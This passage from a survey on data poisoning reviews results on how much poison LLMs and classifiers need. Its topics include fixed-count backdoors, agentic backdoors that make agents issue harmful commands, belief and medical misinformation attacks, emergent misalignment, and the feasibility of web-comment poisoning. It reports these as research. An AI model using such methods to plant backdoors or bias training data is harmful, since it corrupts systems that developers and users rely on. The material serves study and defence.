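| MNIST 1–7, 15% | 6,192 | 4,904 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dogfish, 10% | 32 | 15 | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Dogfish, 20% | 89 | 45 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Dogfish, 30% | 169 | 83 | 2.9 | 5.8 |

Even perfect optimization could not have produced the models of ones and sevens with a leverage above 1. On Dogfish, a better attack might need only half as many points. Attacks on groups within the Adult census data used only 12–16% more points than the lower limit, so a better attack could save few points there.

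The guarantee made the biggest difference for logistic regression, where the KKT attack has to solve a non-convex problem. On Dogfish, 181 poisoned points from the attack with the guarantee lowered accuracy from 98.5% to 72.5%, while the same number from the KKT attack did no harm. Against support vector machines, the two attacks were about equally damaging on the two image datasets. An attack on a model with a convex loss can therefore still be poorly optimized.

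### From one decoy to every harmful model

A zero gradient does not ensure that a network will learn the decoy. A two-layer network with weights u and v, which predicts the sign of uvx, has a zero gradient at u = v = 0 on the clean data alone, so these parameters count as reachable without any poison. Yet training from almost any random start ends at uv = 1. Lu and colleagues mention that the definition could also require stability. Their experiments do not measure reliability, because they trained every victim from the same random seed.

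The definition can also be too strict. Many trainers stop before the gradient reaches zero, so a victim may end up with parameters that are unreachable according to the theory. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) accounts for the path of training by calculating a range for every parameter after each step. The parameters stay inside these ranges whatever the attacker does within his limits. The ranges cover all decoys at once but can be much too wide. In one test, training under actual attacks stayed close to the clean path, while the ranges allowed far larger changes.

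A high τ for one decoy also doesn't imply a high τ for others that cause the same errors. Xu and colleagues face this problem when they use the threshold to judge how hard a targeted attack is. Without designing any poison, they find parameters that misclassify the target, and then apply the theorem to those parameters. Another model that misclassifies the same target might need less poison.

Limiting leverage in general requires finding the lowest threshold among all parameters that raise the test error by a given amount. Lu and colleagues allow for such a set of harmful models in their definition, but acknowledge that searching it may be computationally infeasible. For logistic regression with unrestricted inputs, the one-weight table suggests that the theory sets no limit on leverage, because harmful models with very small weights have thresholds close to zero.

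Limits on the inputs change this. If no permitted point has a gradient longer than G at w, then εn points can cancel the clean gradient only if

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{\|g(\mu)\|}{G}$$

In the one-weight model with the logistic loss, the clean gradient at a weight just below zero has length about 0.5, and a poisoned point at distance 10 has a gradient of length about 5. The attacker therefore needs roughly 10% poison to make the model misclassify every point, even though τ is close to zero.

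For networks, G is harder to calculate and varies with the parameters. The metagradient attack of Engstrom and colleagues helps show how high any barrier can be in practice, because it uses valid pixels and does not commit to a decoy. With the same amount of poison, it did more than ten times as much damage to their CIFAR-10 network as gradient canceling did. Gradient canceling was therefore limited by its decoy or its search, not by what 2.6% poison can do to the network.

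## Leverage in large models trained on web data

The metagradient attack lowered an image classifier's accuracy by 14 percentage points by poisoning 2.6% of its training data. Large language models train on hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or word fragments). For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 2.6% would be almost seven billion tokens, or about four million documents of a few pages each. Few attackers could publish that much and have a developer collect it. The size of the training data therefore protects large models only if an attack must poison a fixed fraction of it, rather than a fixed number of documents.

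### A fixed number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the amount of clean data while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. They pre-trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and they ran each combination with three random seeds.

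Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. They measured its effect by the perplexity of the model's output, which is roughly the number of equally likely choices for the next token, so it is high for gibberish. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

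The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total. The table gives their share of the training data at each size. The last column shows how many documents of the same length would make up 0.1% of the data, a fraction that earlier experiments used.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,000 |
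| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the data, they would have to write 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest, whereas needing 250 documents means the same amount of work for both. If 250 documents were still enough for a training set of ten trillion tokens, they would make up 0.000004% of it, but Souly and colleagues tested only far smaller sets.

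An earlier experiment, reported in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), gives a similar threshold. It used a similar gibberish backdoor on models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor clearly worked at 0.001% of the training data and above, but not at 0.0001%. All the models trained on 100 billion tokens, so the threshold lies between 100,000 and one million poisoned tokens, compared with 168,000 to 420,000 for Souly and colleagues. Because every model trained on the same amount of data, this experiment alone could not show whether the fraction or the absolute amount of poisoned data matters.

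A simple model of training explains why the count could matter. Suppose the victim passes through the data once, in batches of B documents with step size η. Each poisoned document then contributes to exactly one step, and the k poisoned documents together move the parameters by

$$-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_{t_j};\tilde x_j)$$

where t_j is the step at which training reaches document j. The formula contains k but not the number of clean documents. Additional clean data weaken the attack only if they push the same parameters back, and they have little reason to do so when they never contain the trigger. This assumes the same batch size and step size throughout, so it is only a rough account of runs at different scales.

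Experiments on Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, support this account. Souly and colleagues resumed its training from the halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. The attack required more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. They suspect the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data.

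The number of poisoned examples needed also stayed nearly constant in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to add the same language switch to GPT-3.5-turbo with a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a hundredfold increase in data raises the required number by only about five.

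### Triggered gibberish and average error

Researchers call the gibberish backdoor a denial-of-service attack, but it makes the model fail only on inputs that contain the trigger, so it is not indiscriminate. When Zhang and colleagues left the trigger out, the outputs of poisoned and clean models had indistinguishable perplexity. Souly and colleagues compared backdoored and clean versions of Pythia on eight standard benchmarks. The differences ranged from a loss of 1.0 percentage points to a gain of 0.6 and averaged almost exactly zero. The attack therefore has about zero leverage on ordinary test data, even though very few documents are enough to install it.

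Some triggers occur in ordinary use, so the attacker doesn't have to supply them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied attacks that make an agent, a language model that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands, run a harmful command. In one version, the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. In the other, it was a type of text that appears naturally on the machines of a chosen organization. The second version resembles a subpopulation attack, since it causes errors on the ordinary requests of one group of users.

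Leverage is hard to interpret for an attack like this. Suppose one in 10,000 ordinary prompts contains the trigger and the model fails on every prompt that does. The average error then rises by 0.01 percentage points. With a poisoning fraction of 0.1%, the leverage is 0.1. With a fraction of 0.00016%, as in the largest of Souly and colleagues' models, it is about 60. Users see the same number of errors in both cases. When an attack needs a fixed number of documents, leverage grows with the amount of clean data, so the number of poisoned documents and the absolute rise in error are more informative than leverage.

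### Backdoors after later training

Before releasing a pre-trained model, developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then usually train it further on human preferences or by rewarding it for completing tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their poisoned models and then trained them on human preferences, using clean data for both stages. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The fourth, a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, didn't make it measurably less safe.

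Souly and colleagues tested later training only in simulation, by teaching the Pythia model to answer German questions in English. Afterwards, the backdoor almost never switched the language. This training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour, which ordinary later training might not do. Their main result therefore concerns what a model learns in pre-training, and does not establish that 250 documents would affect a finished product.

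Hu and colleagues followed the process of real model development more closely. They pre-trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them, trained them on preferences and rewarded them for completing command-line tasks. Only the pre-training data contained poison. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the agent issued the harmful command at least once. The table gives the results after the last training stage with 0.1% poison, averaged over three seeds.

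| Parameters | Trigger that occurs naturally | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Larger models were more vulnerable, and later training did little to remove the backdoor. Poisoning hardly changed performance on clean benchmarks, where the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one averaged 58.3%.

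The rare-trigger attack became weak at much lower poisoning fractions. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents, but theirs were longer, so both sets contained roughly 500,000 tokens. An amount of poison that reliably produces gibberish is therefore not enough to reliably plant a more complex behaviour that survives later training.

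The random seed also mattered. The 1.4% comes from a single run. With 0.1% poison, the same seed gave a success rate of 20.0%, about twice the average of the three seeds, so the other two must have averaged less than 6%.

### Changing what a model says without a trigger

The fourth kind of attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, belief manipulation, has no trigger. They chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and added dialogues that always favoured one side, which for the factual comparisons was the wrong one. With 0.1% poison, models of all sizes tested shifted towards the attacker's choice, even on questions with new wording and after later training. Any user who asks about one of these comparisons can receive the biased answer, but the attack does not aim to affect answers on other subjects.

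Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested smaller fractions of poison, from 0.001% to 0.1%. They biased models towards one company in each of three pairs of competitors. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at a given fraction the largest received 20 times as much poison as the smallest. But the bias after pre-training was about the same at all sizes, particularly at the higher fractions.

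If the bias depended only on the amount of poison, it should have grown with the training set, unless it was already close to its maximum. The result suggests that the poisoned fraction still matters when there is no trigger. This is plausible because a larger training set also contains more clean text about the companies. The poison has to counteract that text, much as Nightshade's poisoned images had to outweigh the clean images of one concept.

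Model size also had the opposite effect to the one Hu and colleagues observed. After Graf and colleagues fine-tuned their models on clean data, the smallest kept about 40% of the bias, while the larger ones kept less than 15%. The experiments differ in the behaviour studied, the later training and the range of model sizes, so there may be no single rule for how scale affects poisoning.

Even a small shift could be dangerous when the false information is medical. Alber, Yang and colleagues inserted medical misinformation into a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, reports that replacing as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful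 completions at 4.8% and reports that scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

The 4.8% applies only to prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so dividing it by 0.001 gives a leverage of 4,800 for those prompts alone. If they made up one in a thousand prompts, and the figure means percentage points, the average error across all prompts would rise by 0.0048 points and the leverage would be 4.8. If they made up one in 100,000, it would be about 0.05. The unchanged benchmark scores suggest that the damage was confined to medicine, as expected from a subpopulation attack.

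Models that learn from images and their captions are open to similar attacks. They usually learn by contrastive training, which gives an image and its caption similar features and pushes apart the features of mismatched images and captions. Developers can collect image-caption pairs from the web without labelling them. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), Carlini and Terzis note that attacks on ordinary classifiers typically require the attacker to get poisoned examples into a curated dataset, which may be difficult. They show that targeted poisoning and backdoors also work on uncurated data. They report that the poisoned model still performs well in most standard settings, so these attacks are not indiscriminate either.

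### How average quality depends on the fraction

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured general damage directly. They trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether the training data contained poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text. To get a measurable effect, they used larger fractions than research on backdoors does. The relative rise in perplexity approximately followed a power law,

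$$\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\;\approx\;C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where P is perplexity and the exponent a is not a whole number. Both C and a changed during training, and both were higher for larger models. Halder and colleagues label the poison random, so an attacker who optimized it might do more damage.

The exponent a determines how quickly the damage from a fixed number of poisoned documents shrinks as the training set grows. In the table above, going from 12 to 260 billion tokens makes the poisoned fraction 22 times smaller. If C and a stayed the same, the damage would become 22 times smaller for a = 1 and about 470 times smaller for a = 2. The effect of a fixed number of documents on average quality would therefore gradually become negligible, although the same number can still be enough to plant a backdoor.

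Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss should normally give a = 2. In one dimension, suppose that the clean loss near its minimum is ½hθ² and that the poisoned data have a slope g there. For small ε, the loss on the mixture is about ½hθ² + εgθ, so training moves the parameter to θ = −εg/h. The resulting rise in clean loss is

$$\frac12\,h\left(\frac{\varepsilon g}{h}\right)^2=\frac{g^2}{2h}\,\varepsilon^2$$

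Half as much poison moves the parameter half as far but does a quarter of the damage, because the clean loss is flat at its minimum. Leverage therefore falls towards zero as the poisoned fraction shrinks. It stays constant only if a is 1.

This argument depends on the attacker using the same kind of poisoned points when he has fewer of them. In the one-weight model, he could compensate for a smaller ε by moving the points further out, to a distance of more than 1/ε. He has less room to do this with text, because every token has to come from a fixed vocabulary.

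To explain exponents that are not whole numbers, Halder and colleagues study a linear model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. The trainer limits the influence of extreme examples and can afford a looser limit when there is less poison. A looser limit preserves more of the clean information, but it also allows each poisoned point to pull harder. If the probability that the size of a clean example exceeds t is t^(−q), the damage grows as

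$$\varepsilon^{\,q/(q+2)}\quad\text{or}\quad\varepsilon^{\,2-2/q}$$

The first result applies when the number of features grows in proportion to the number of training examples, and the second when there are many more examples than features. For q = 4, the exponents are 2/3 and 3/2. Reducing the poison from 1% to 0.01% then cuts the damage by a factor of 22 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so leverage rises almost fivefold in the first and falls tenfold in the second.

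A small fraction of poisoned data can thus be especially efficient or nearly harmless, depending on how much clean data the victim has for each feature. However, this result comes from a linear model. Halder and colleagues hypothesize that ending a language model's training after a limited time has a similar effect to limiting extreme examples.

### Broad changes from narrow data

The attacks without a trigger changed answers only on the subjects that the poison covered, but fine-tuning can have much wider effects. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes research on one such effect, called **emergent misalignment**. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to open questions about unrelated subjects such as power and social views. The model could still refuse directly harmful requests, so it had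 not simply lost its safety training. Other researchers produced the same effect by fine-tuning three families of open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Changing a single weight matrix by the product of two vectors was enough to produce the effect.

Targeted image attacks had low leverage because each poisoned point affected only inputs near it. In emergent misalignment, training examples about one subject change a model's answers about many others, even though no one optimized the examples to do this. A poisoning method that generalized this way could in principle do general damage without a separate set of examples for each subject.

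The experiments do not yet demonstrate a high-leverage attack, because the narrow examples make up the whole fine-tuning set and have no ordinary fine-tuning data to compete with. The poisoning fraction is therefore uninformative, as it is for unlearnable examples when every image is altered. An attacker who controls only part of the data would have to produce the effect in a mixture, and experiments would have to measure its strength at different shares of narrow data.

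The damage also varies between test questions, as Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They also found that the model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning help to predict how misaligned its answer will be afterwards. They treat emergent misalignment as a matter of how models generalize from narrow data, so it can arise by accident, when a developer fine-tunes on flawed examples, as well as through poisoning. Misaligned answers are a different kind of harm from wrong ones, so comparing them with the rise in classification error would require a common measure.

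### Poison on the open web

A poisoned page affects a model only if a crawler collects it and the developer's filters keep it. Graf and colleagues estimated how often this would happen to comments that an attacker posts on other people's websites. They simulated the comments by inserting them into archived pages. About 3.4% of the pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates suggests that an attacker's comments could reach the training data through about 0.13% of all pages.

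At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Lowering a model's general quality this way would be much harder. Even if the attacker tried every page, poison would reach only 0.13% of documents and make up a much smaller share of the tokens, because the comments averaged fewer than 40 words. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In a test, this rewriting removed gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims.

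Propaganda already reaches the archives that developers use for training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traced articles from Pravda, a network of websites that spreads Russian propaganda, in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. The number of English-language articles grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 in November 2025. Their share of the archive is probably far below 0.001%, the smallest fraction tested in the experiments on beliefs and medical misinformation. DFRLab still expects the articles to bias models on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, but its count establishes only that they are in the archive. To affect a model, they would also have to survive filtering and compete with other reporting on the same subjects.

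Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes Poison Fountain, a campaign by people in the AI industry to damage models generally. They ask website owners to link to pages of incorrect or harmful information, so that crawlers will collect it and models trained on it will become less accurate. In an online discussion of the project, *Poison Fountain*, one supporter argued that temporarily making AI worse would let opponents organize, while another participant doubted that developers would ever give up.

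No one appears to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect on a trained model. To lower a model's average quality, the campaign's pages would probably have to make up a noticeable fraction of the training data after filtering. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, even 0.1% is ten billion tokens, or about six million documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. If the errors on the pages are unrelated, they may also partly cancel, as random labels do in image classification. A coordinated set of false claims about one subject would need far less text, but its effect would be correspondingly narrow.
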